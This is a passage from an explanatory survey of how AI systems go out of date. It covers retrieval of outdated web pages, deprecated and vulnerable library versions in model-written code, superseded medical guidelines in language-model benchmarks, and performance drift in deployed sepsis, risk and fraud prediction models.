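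*1 − (m/w)(1 − e^(−w/m))*.

If football coaches stay 18 months on average, 27% of the pages that pass a twelve-month filter name a former coach. With a one-month filter, only about 3% do. For a monarch who reigns for 20 years, less than 3% of pages are out of date even with the twelve-month filter. A short filter also removes old documents that are still valid. A tenancy law from 1998 may still be in force, but a system that accepts only recent pages would miss the law itself and find blog posts about it.

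Ranking by date keeps old documents available and moves newer ones up. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on sets of one current and two outdated documents, ranking them by a score that combined relevance and recency. This reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o. The benefit was small when the documents had no dates, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

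Document order also affects accuracy, but the better order differs between models. In one HoH test, the context held one current, one outdated and five irrelevant passages. Llama 3.1 70B answered 86% of questions correctly with the newest passage first and 73% with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5 7B answered 38% correctly with the newest first and 60% with the oldest first.

Hu and colleagues also had a model judge each document's relevance and reliability and pass on only the ones it accepted. When the set included fabricated pages with visible addresses, this filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43% to 58% but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 35% to 20%. With only natural pages, it slightly lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score.

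Explicitly marking superseded facts has the strongest experimental result. In the 50 reversals, large models almost always switched answers once they had an end date. In the notation used earlier, a record that Tom Wolf was governor from January 2015 to January 2023 gives *a(f, t)* for every date in that period. The system can then answer questions about the past and the present from the same records, which it couldn't do if it deleted the old ones.

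A document usually can't include the date its contents went out of date, because nobody knew that date when it was written, so someone has to add it later. A company can do this for its own policies, and publishers of legislation often do it for laws, but nobody does it for the web as a whole. It should be easiest in an agent's memory, where the software that saves a user's new address can add an end date to the old one at the same time. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend retiring or marking obsolete facts in this way, though they haven't tested it.

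## What errors does outdated knowledge cause in software and medicine?

Most web pages don't show when their contents stopped being true, but software libraries and medical guidelines are more likely to. Programmers who retire a function often announce it and name a replacement, and a medical society that changes its advice publishes a new, dated version. A model trained on both the old and new text therefore has more help telling them apart than it does with facts about football coaches or Vietnamese wards.

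### Deprecated calls

A library is ready-made code for use in other programs. Its API (application programming interface) is the set of functions it offers and the rules for using them, such as which inputs each one takes. A line of code that uses a function is a call. Maintainers publish a library in numbered versions, and a new version may add, change or remove functions. Before removing a function, they usually deprecate it, which means telling users to stop calling it.

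SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, used to offer a function that sorts numbers into ranges and counts how many fall in each. Its maintainers deprecated and removed it, and now direct users to the version in another library, NumPy:

```
scipy.histogram(ages, bins=10)    # old call
numpy.histogram(ages, bins=10)    # replacement
```

Calling a function that has been removed from SciPy stops the program with an error. But years of tutorials and forum answers may still contain the call, so a model may repeat it for the same reason it may repeat the name of a former chief executive. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an early measurement by Chong Wang, Kaifeng Huang and others, who reported in 2025 that models used deprecated calls at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries.

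A deprecated call can keep working for some time. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, collected 830 deprecated items from 33 libraries and ran a working call to each one in successive releases. In 68.6% of cases, the call still worked after the maintainers had announced the deprecation. In one SciPy example, the maintainers had deleted the original definition but left a redirect that kept the old call working. By August 2025, however, 753 of the 830 items had lost their original definition, stopped working, or both. A model that repeats a deprecated call may therefore produce a program that runs today but breaks at the next upgrade.

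### One library, many versions

Programmers often can't use the newest version of a library because other parts of their system depend on an older one. A request for code is then ambiguous unless it states the version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) removed this ambiguity by stating the version in each of its 328 problems, which cover changes in 26 Python libraries. Several of the largest commercial models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote code that passed hidden tests for between 48% and 51% of the problems.

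The versions came out between 2014 and 2023, a period that most of the models' training data covered. That data probably included the right code for each version, along with code for several others, and the models had to pick the code that matched the version number in the prompt. In one task, GPT-4o mini had to draw a chart with a bandwidth of 1.5 using version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a plotting library. It used the parameter `bw`, which was already deprecated in that version in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

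Misra and colleagues also let models try again after seeing the error from a sample test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 49% to 66%, and GPT-4.1's from 49% to 63%. A programmer who runs the code and pastes the error message back into the chat should get a similar benefit, if the code produces one. In the Seaborn example, though, the message came from the researchers' own test, which looked for the old parameter by name.

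Real projects combine several libraries, each with its own version. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such combinations, covering 202 versions of 36 libraries. Two small open models, CodeGemma 7B and CodeLlama 13B, solved less than 1% of the tasks that required writing a program from scratch at the first attempt. Every model did better at adapting a working program to new versions, presumably because the existing program already settles most of the decisions. These models are also all old, so the scores are a better guide to the task's difficulty than to the performance of today's coding tools.

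### Does current documentation help?

Ashik and colleagues tested whether models can use a library change described in the prompt. They collected 270 changes that appeared in Python libraries after December 2023. Maintainers had deprecated a function in 45 cases, modified one in 128, and added one in 97. All eleven models had earlier training cutoffs, apparently including CodeLlama, which came out in August 2023.

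Each model had to write a short program that used the changed function. In the simplest condition, the prompt only described the change. A second condition added the official documentation, and a third also told the model to reason through the change first and check its finished code against the documentation.

| Programs | Description only | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and checking |
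|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the update at least partly | 75% | 93% | 95% |
| Ran, among those that followed it | 43% | 66% | 74% |
| Followed it and ran, among all programs | 34% | 58% | 67% |

We calculated the last row from the paper's counts. The paper gives the share of programs that ran only among those that had followed the update, which makes the results look better than a user would find them. It also reports an 11% improvement from reasoning and checking, but this is relative to the earlier rate. The absolute increase was about 7.5 percentage points.

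Documentation helps, but a third of the programs still failed in the best condition. Ashik and colleagues had another language model sort the 976 failures by cause. It counted 56 programs that contained the old call, either alone or alongside the new one, and 82 that ignored the update's requirements. Roughly 370 had adopted the update but failed for unrelated reasons, such as syntax errors. Much of the failure rate therefore reflects the models' weak programming ability rather than outdated knowledge. The smallest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the strongest was GPT-4o mini, from 2024.

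Models had the most trouble with modified functions. A model can copy a new function name from the prompt, but when only the parameters change, the old code still looks right. In 43% of the cases where a model failed to adopt a modification, it called the correct function but ignored the change to its parameters.

Some of the recorded failures would not have mattered to a user. When GPT-4o mini was told to use `numpy.unique_values`, which was new in NumPy 2.0, it called the older `numpy.unique` and named the result after the new function. The program did not follow the prompt, but it would still have listed the distinct values correctly.

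### Library versions with known security flaws

A model can write a correct call to a library and still choose an outdated version of that library. Python projects often have a requirements file, which lists the libraries to install and may specify an exact version of each. If a specified version has a security flaw, every project that copies the file gets the flaw. Researchers record publicly known flaws in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue.

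*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that chose version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library. That version installs without an error but has seven known vulnerabilities.

To measure how common this is, they gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. One prompt told the model to write each library's version in a comment beside the line that loads it. Another asked for a requirements file. They then looked up every version in a vulnerability database from February 2026. When models wrote versions in comments, between 37% and 56% of the tasks included at least one version with a known flaw. For most models, the database rated roughly two thirds to three quarters of the vulnerable versions as high or critical in severity.

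The table shows the three commercial models.

| Model | Tasks with a known flaw, versions in comments | Tasks with a known flaw, requirements file | Library uses given a version in the requirements file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 28% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 31% | 8% |

The requirements-file results don't measure only the models' knowledge. The models usually left the version out, and Wang and colleagues then substituted the newest release, which can itself have a known flaw. GPT-5.4 specified a version for about 176 of its 2,728 library uses, but the severity count for this condition covers 427 vulnerable uses, so at least 251 of those must have come from the substitution.

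For GPT-5.4, the difference of 18 percentage points between the two conditions is probably a better guide than the 46% to the harm its version choices cause, though a rough one, since the two prompts also led the model to write different programs. The sample raises the rates further, because Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and gave rarely used libraries about the same chance of selection as popular ones. A flaw in a library also doesn't endanger a program that never uses the faulty part.

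In 72% to 91% of cases, the vulnerability was public before the model's knowledge cutoff, so the warning could already have been in the training data. The versions that models gave most often predated the models' cutoffs by 9 to 31 months. Across all ten models, 43% of the version numbers given for NumPy were 1.24.3. Older version numbers have had more time to spread through tutorials and forum answers, which would explain why models from different companies often give the same ones. If so, models with later cutoffs would give newer versions, but still not current ones.

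Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying version limits from an outside source substantially reduced the number of vulnerable choices. This is consistent with outdated knowledge being the cause, since an instruction to be careful adds no information about which versions are safe, whereas a package index or vulnerability database can be searched for it.

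### How medical advice is superseded

A clinical guideline sets out a medical organisation's recommendations for diagnosing or treating a condition. A committee bases them on the available trials and revises them some years later, when there is new evidence. The new edition replaces the old one as advice, but the old edition and the articles that cite it remain in the medical literature.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites a change in the Spanish guideline on rectal cancer. In some patients, treatment before surgery works so well that doctors can no longer find the tumour, which is called a complete response. The 2021 guideline suggested reserving "watch and wait", in which doctors monitor the patient instead of operating, for clinical trials and individually selected patients, and did not formally recommend it. Under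 the 2025 guideline, doctors should present it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response, because the cancer outcomes are comparable to those of surgery.

A patient who gets the 2021 advice today might have part of the bowel removed without hearing about an alternative. If the operation went well and the cancer never returned, neither the patient nor the surgeon would have reason to suspect the advice was old.

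### Current, outdated or simply wrong

Guan and colleagues built TempoMed-Bench from changes of this kind. They searched a public archive of medical papers for guidelines and linked successive editions by the same organisation on the same topic. One language model extracted recommendations that had changed, and another checked that the old and new versions concerned the same patients and the same decision. This produced 721 multiple-choice questions, each with one option from the newer guideline, one from the older, two that match neither, and "I do not know".

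One question is whether a 45-year-old Korean woman meets the criteria for obesity if she has a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, fatty liver and blood results that indicate diabetes. Under the 2022 Korean guideline she does not, because her body mass index is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, doctors also consider her waist measurement and other conditions, and the expected answer is clinical obesity. The question names the guideline and its year, so it isn't ambiguous.

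| Model | Newer guideline | Older guideline | Neither | "I do not know" | Invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

When GPT-5 chose one of the three wrong answers to a medical question, it chose the older recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. This may be partly because the older recommendation comes from a real guideline, while a language model invented the other two wrong answers.

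GPT-4o's accuracy was far below GPT-5's, mainly because it declined to answer so often. On the questions each model answered, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time and GPT-5 80%. GPT-5 gave the outdated recommendation in 15% of cases, twice as often as GPT-4o. A doctor may well prefer an assistant that often declines to answer over one that gives outdated advice that frequently.

Guan and colleagues plotted some models' accuracy by guideline year, and it fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, without a sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff. They suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in the training data, as with chief executives and provinces. That would explain a decline before the cutoff, but not why a model does reasonably well on guidelines published after it. The model may have learned from the trials behind a new recommendation, which often come out years before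 the guideline. The questions for different years also cover different diseases, and the later ones might just be harder.

A less flattering explanation for the missing drop is that a test-taker can sometimes guess the newer recommendation. In a published example about radiotherapy safety checklists, the question mentions automatically filled-in values and alerts for readings outside the allowed range. The correct option mentions both features and is much longer than the others. Someone who knew nothing about the guideline could pick it because it sounds the most modern.

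Guan and colleagues repeated the questions with the year of the older guideline, so that the older recommendation became correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been for the newer guidelines. They suggest that models may forget historical knowledge during training. But a preference for the more elaborate option could also explain the drop, because a model that always chose that option would do well with the recent year and badly with the earlier one. Testing people without medical training on the same questions would show how much guessing contributes.

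In a further test, the researchers asked whether the old recommendation applied in each year from 2000 to 2026, and asked the same about the new one. A model with accurate information about when the guideline changed would switch both answers in the right year. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the guidelines and gave an irregular pattern for 78%. This standard is demanding because each guideline requires 54 answers. If one wrong answer spoils the pattern, a model that is right 98% of the time would produce a perfect one in only 0.98^54, or about 34%, of cases. Some of the years also precede the older guideline, so the right answer for those years is unclear.

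Search tools for medical literature gave mixed results. One toolkit raised GPT-5's accuracy on the newer guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, while another lowered it to 76.6%. (The 79.7% is higher than the 70.7% in the table, apparently because it leaves out invalid replies and "I do not know".) In one failure the researchers examined, the system retrieved the right guideline along with other documents, and the model still answered wrongly. GPT-5, released in 2025, was the newest model tested, so current systems may do better.

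### Agreeing with both versions

In DriftMedQA, the models had to accept or reject a single recommendation instead of choosing between two. For *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 195 recommendations from guidelines on diabetes and HIV-associated infections that were current in February 2025. They wrote an "outdated" counterpart to each one themselves, for example by raising a diagnostic threshold for blood sugar, changing the age group or replacing one drug with another. A language model then placed each version in eleven patient scenarios, some of which added a social circumstance or a bias such as the patient's own diagnosis, for a total of 4,290 cases.

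GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. Both models tended to endorse recommendations of either kind. Ministral 8B rejected 80% of the altered recommendations, the most of the seven models, but its average score across the two kinds was no higher than 60%, so it endorsed at most 40% of the current ones. Its 80% isn't evidence that it knew the guidelines better, because it rejected most recommendations of both kinds.

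A fairer way to read these numbers is to compare how often a model endorsed each version. GPT-4o endorsed the current version in 90% of cases and the altered one in 60.5%, so it could tell them apart to some extent. For Qwen2.5-72B the rates were 92% and 72%. (The same Qwen model had written the scenarios, which may have affected its results.)

DriftMedQA tests whether a model notices an altered recommendation, but it can't show how often models repeat real superseded advice, because the researchers invented the old versions. A model can't have learned a threshold from an old edition if no guideline ever recommended it. In 53 of the 195 pairs, the versions differ only in the strength of the wording, such as "may consider" instead of "should recommend", and a doctor might find both acceptable in a particular case.

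Wu and colleagues gave the models the two current recommendations that best matched each case, and the right one was among them 92% of the time. Llama 3 8B then contradicted itself more often. Among the pairs where it endorsed at least one version, it endorsed both in 70%, up from 45% without the documents. The researchers suspect that a relevant document can make a model more likely to agree with whatever recommendation the question contains, even when a detail such as a dose or an age limit differs. Adjusting the model's weights as well reduced the contradictions.

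### Which mistakes do people notice?

When a program calls a function that no longer exists, it stops with an error message that usually includes the function's name. The programmer learns of the mistake within seconds and loses little more than time. A test suite can catch the same mistake before anyone uses the program. This quick feedback is probably why models improved so much in GitChameleon after being given an error message.

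But only some software errors are visible in this way. A deprecated call may keep working for several releases, with at most an easily missed warning. A library version with a security flaw can pass every test, because the tests check what the program does for ordinary users, not what an attacker could make it do. A model's preference for old versions can cause both visible and hidden errors. Wang and colleagues found that many of the versions the models chose would not install under Python 3.12, which a programmer would notice at once. The versions that did install could leave a project open to attack.

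Outdated medical advice doesn't trigger an error message, as outdated code can. It is written in the same professional language as current advice and may cite real trials whose results doctors once had good reason to follow, so checking that the references exist won't reveal the problem. Wu and colleagues mention intensive control of blood sugar in critically ill patients, which earlier evidence had favoured. The large NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, found that it increased mortality compared with conventional control. Before 2009, a careful doctor could have looked up the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion, and a model that reproduces that evidence today can make the same case just as persuasively.

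Patients' outcomes don't reveal the mistake quickly either. Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that 27% of patients die under an old treatment and 25% under a new one. A difference of this size matters when thousands of people receive a treatment. But to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 7,500 patients in each group. A single doctor would see patients recover and die under both treatments, and could not tell from experience which was better.

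In medicine, it helps to look up the guideline itself and its publication date, then check whether the organisation has replaced it. This takes a few minutes, and a doctor is more likely than a patient to know where to look.

### Wrong answers and documented harm

Guan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested models on written questions, not with real patients. Neither paper reports that a model's outdated advice harmed anyone, and their results can't show whether such harm has occurred elsewhere. They also can't show how often ordinary medical answers are out of date, because the researchers deliberately chose recommendations that had changed or altered the recommendations themselves. GPT-5 picked the older advice on 15% of those questions, but many questions that people ask about their health concern advice that has been stable for decades.

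An outdated answer harms a patient only if someone relies on it, no doctor or pharmacist catches it, and the older treatment is worse for that particular patient. If one in ten outdated answers remained after each of these three steps, one in a thousand would cause harm. These studies did not measure any of the three rates, and the true rates could be much higher or lower.

Wang and colleagues counted known flaws in the library versions used in code that models had written for a test, so their results likewise show exposure to attack rather than actual break-ins. Several of the developers and communities they contacted acknowledged the problem.

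If an attack happened, investigators would have a good chance of tracing it, because a requirements file can preserve the exact version the model specified. A medical case would be harder to reconstruct, because investigators would need the conversation with the model, the guideline in force that day and a record of what the patient or doctor did next. A chat that a patient had at home is unlikely to be in the hospital's files.

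## How do prediction systems fail when conditions change?

Hospitals, banks and card companies use models that produce a number instead of text, such as the probability that a patient will deteriorate or that a payment is fraudulent. Often the number matters only when it passes a threshold and sets off an alert. Like language models, these prediction systems reflect the world as it was when developers collected their training data. Their errors are easier to count than a chatbot's, because someone usually records whether the patient deteriorated.

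### The same model with fewer cases

Suppose a model raises an alert for 80% of patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). If 100 out of 1,000 patients have the condition, there will be 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 80/170, or 47%, of alerts are correct. If the condition becomes rarer and only 20 patients have it, there will be 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and only 14% are correct. In general, if a share *π* of patients has the condition, the share of correct alerts is

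*0.8π / (0.8π + 0.1(1 − π))*.

This is prior shift. The model hasn't changed, but about one in seven of its alerts now identifies a sick patient, down from almost one in two. Its overall accuracy rises slightly, from 89.0% to 89.8%, because it classifies healthy patients more accurately and there are now more of them. AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem either because, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* points out, it doesn't depend on how common the condition is.

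A developer who knows the new rate can correct the probabilities. The odds that a patient has the condition have gone from 1/9 to 1/49, so multiplying each patient's odds by 9/49 turns a 47% risk into 14%. But the correction doesn't make the alerts more useful. To get back to 47%, the hospital would have to raise the threshold and miss more of the patients who are ill.

Real systems can be close to the lower figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, so only 14.5% of its alerts were correct.

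### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Sepsis is dangerous organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's hospital set its alert threshold at 6, and many others used 5 or 6, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

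In April 2020, three to four weeks after the Michigan hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses there were reporting more sepsis alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused the alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in Michigan and three other health systems. They aligned the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

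| Start of week, relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 43% more alerts a day than three weeks before it, although they had 35% fewer patients. They had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many relatively healthy people. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, there would still have been only 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients, or 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, from the model misjudging COVID-19, or from both.

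In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to a medical journal, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off. He also co-wrote the more cautious study of the 24 hospitals, which did not check whether the alerts were correct and notes that cancelled surgery and sicker patients could explain the higher share of patients with alerts.

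Many of the alerts may well have been correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis caused by the virus in 28.2% of the patients who tested positive at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. An alert for such a patient counts as correct only if "sepsis" includes viral sepsis. Even a correct alert may not have helped much, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. The counts are good evidence that alerts surged but weak evidence that the model had become less accurate. Pausing the model made sense either way, because the nurses couldn't keep up with the alerts.

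Michigan later turned the alerts back on and used the original model until it adopted a new version in late 2024. Epic had released that version in 2022 and lets each hospital tune it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. It did better than the original at all four, but only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Michigan had the lowest figure, compared with 25% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though sepsis was slightly more common at Michigan. The difference came from specificity, which was 83% at Michigan and 94% at Emory. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the 2018 version.

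### How much do deployed systems decline?

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million people by their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for each year from 2016, when the training data was collected, to 2020. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, 18.3% had one of these outcomes in 2016 and 14.3% in 2020, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. There was no significant decline before the pandemic.

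Almost all of the drop in the share of flagged veterans who had the outcome is due to prior shift, meaning that the outcome became rarer. It fell from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, while the system still flagged a tenth of them. In 2016, the flagged group included 48% of the veterans who went on to have the outcome. If it had included the same percentage in 2020, about 14.4% of flagged veterans would have had the outcome, very close to what Kolla and colleagues found. The model's AUROC also remained stable, though its probabilities became less accurate for the veterans at highest risk.

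Some of the "false positives" may have been as ill as the model predicted, because many people stayed away from hospitals in 2020. The drop still affected how the organisation measured its own work. One of its quality measures is the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which barely changed between 2018 (2.9%) and 2020 (2.8%). But the share of false positives among those who received it rose from 61% to 69%, so the measure now described a rather different group of people.

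*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports a decline that went beyond prior shift. The study followed four systems at one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One system predicted which patients would need intensive care within a day. Its AUROC fell only from 0.82 before deployment to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Its calibration (how well the predicted probabilities match the observed rates) got worse much sooner.

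Kopanitsa measured calibration by a slope that is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. For this system, the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. At 0.71, if nothing else is wrong, about 73% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% have the outcome, as do about 11% of those with a predicted risk of 5%. The model still puts patients in roughly the right order, but a ward that acts on predicted risks above 10% will miss some patients whose actual risk is above 10%. The systems are anonymous and all come from one organisation, so it's hard to say how typical they are.

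Calibration matters most when a hospital adds up the probabilities, such as to estimate how many beds it will need. If every probability is 5 percentage points too low, the ranking of patients is unaffected, but the hospital will plan for five too few beds for every 100 patients. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports something similar with real records. An unchanged emergency-department model had a higher AUROC in 2018 to 2023 than on its training data (0.875 versus 0.860), but its average daily error in predicting beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because predicted and actual totals tend to match on the training data.

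Results for finance are harder to find. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a fraud detector on four successive periods of data. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises how many alerts are correct at different thresholds, fell by 46%. The sharpest decline came as the fraud rate dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%, which alone would reduce the share of correct alerts by only about a tenth. Retrained versions did better but also declined. The test used a benchmark rather than a bank's live system, and the detector's initial F1 score was already poor.

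Some models hold up quite well. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model for predicting deaths after surgery whose AUROC was lower in use than in development, a statistically significant but modest drop. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 people admitted to intensive care, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms.

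### Do 91% of models get worse with age?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how models age in several industries. They used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network on each dataset, giving 128 model-dataset pairs. They left out datasets with sudden jumps and kept only pairs that predicted well at the start.

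In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date and tested it on data from some days later. They measured its ageing by the ratio

*E = (mean squared error at a given age) / (mean squared error at training)*.

A ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs, but they give no minimum size for what counts as degradation, so the figure doesn't show how bad it was. The pairs are also far from representative of deployed systems, because 26 of the 32 datasets came from airports or the stock market. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly warns that 91% is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

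For stocks, the ratio may partly measure the price level. If a stock rises from $50 to $100 and a model's predictions are still off by 2%, the typical error goes from $1 to $2 and the squared error quadruples. By this definition the model has degraded badly, although an investor would find it as good as before.

Vela and colleagues argue that model ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. I don't think this is quite right. A trained model is a fixed function, so its average error can grow only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes, though the change may be too small to see on a chart. Their results do show that models differ greatly in how sensitive they are to such changes. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated, while a linear regression trained on the same data remained accurate.

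### Watching for drift

A hospital or bank can monitor a model's inputs, outputs or errors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to compare inputs, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of last year's patients were under 50 and 45% of this month's are, the gap at that age is 15 percentage points. The test then estimates how easily chance could produce a gap as large as the biggest one at any age.

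Whether a test raises an alarm depends heavily on the number of patients. At the usual 5% level, two groups of 100 would need to differ by about 19 points to trigger an alarm, while two groups of 100,000 would need to differ by only 0.6 points, which may be too small to matter. Testing many inputs also produces false alarms. With 40 inputs and no real change, about two would fail a 5% test by chance. *AEGIS*, a system for overseeing medical models, corrects for the number of tests, combines them into a drift score and raises its main alarm when the score reaches 0.90.

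A change in inputs does not always make a model less accurate. Suppose a model correctly gives patients over 70 a risk of 20% and younger patients a risk of 5%. If the share of older patients doubles from 20% to 40%, the average risk rises from 8% to 11%, but each prediction is as accurate as before. Vela and colleagues found that errors in one series of patient data barely changed for several years, although the data drifted downwards.

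Stable inputs can also hide concept drift. Suppose 100 patients a month arrive with a fever, and 30 of them have a bacterial infection. A year later, 100 still arrive each month, but a new virus is spreading and only 10 have a bacterial infection. A monitor that counts fevers would detect no change, while a model that relies on fever would still put each patient's risk of a bacterial infection at 30%, three times the true rate. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives a slower, real example in which heart-risk predictions in England became less accurate over the years, probably because more people were taking statins, which lower the risk.

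Only the true outcomes can show whether a model still works, and they arrive late. For the systems Kopanitsa followed, the shortest wait was one to three days, for a transfer to intensive care, and the longest was two to eight weeks, for a confirmed diagnosis. Outcomes for the veterans' score take 90 days. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within a year has to wait a year to check January's predictions in full, and it makes another year's worth of loans in the meantime.

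Kopanitsa suggests watching for missing or delayed inputs during this wait. In all four systems, calibration was worse in periods when more inputs were missing, whereas changes in patient demographics made little difference. This is only an association in four systems, but hospitals can check for missing data immediately and with little effort. They can also count alerts. In Michigan, nurses gave the first warning when they noticed too many alerts, long before anyone had analysed the outcomes.

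### When a prediction changes the outcome

Even accurate records of outcomes can mislead once people act on a model's predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of deteriorating, and the ward gives extra care to anyone above 20%. If the extra care halves the risk, 15 of them deteriorate instead of 30. Someone checking the records would conclude that the model had overestimated the risk. A new model trained on those records would give such patients a 15% risk, which is below the threshold. The ward would then stop the extra care, and 30 in every 100 such patients would deteriorate.

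This could account for some of the decline Kopanitsa measured, since staff were using the scores. If staff prevent some of the outcomes among high-risk patients, the highest predictions will look too high and the calibration slope will fall, even if the model hasn't got worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls such loops an under-recognised threat to clinical validity. Recording who received extra care helps, but the developer also needs data on similar patients who didn't, and a hospital can't ethically withhold care just to collect it.

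Feedback can also keep outcomes out of the data. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists feedback among the causes of change in credit, fraud and health data. A bank that rejects everyone below a certain score never finds out which of them would have repaid. If its model wrongly gives self-employed plumbers low scores, the next model will have hardly any of their loans to learn from. To get this information, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally reject and accept the losses.

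Hospital data may be missing because nobody ordered a test. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes how a sepsis model could give a patient a low score simply because there are few test results. The low score could then reassure the doctor, who puts off the tests that might raise it. The paper calls this a theoretical risk and doesn't document a case.

Doctors' decisions can also affect a model's predictions. The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The doctor would then get an alert about something they had already acted on, but the alert might still count as a successful prediction in a test of the model.

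Finlayson and colleagues suggest first running a model in a new setting without showing its scores to staff. The predictions don't affect the outcomes recorded in that period, so the hospital can fairly measure how the model performs on its own patients. This doesn't show how the model will perform once staff respond to the scores, or after the mix of patients next changes.

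## Can a trained model be brought up to date?

A hospital with an outdated sepsis model can train a new one on data from last year's patients. Developers of language models can also retrain from scratch, but that means processing trillions of tokens of text, so researchers have looked for ways to change an existing model's weights with less computation.

### Starting again or carrying on

To retrain from scratch, a developer sets the weights to random values, repeats pre-training on a corpus that includes recent text, and then repeats post-training. This discards the old model entirely, but the corpus still contains the old web pages, which can still outnumber the new ones.

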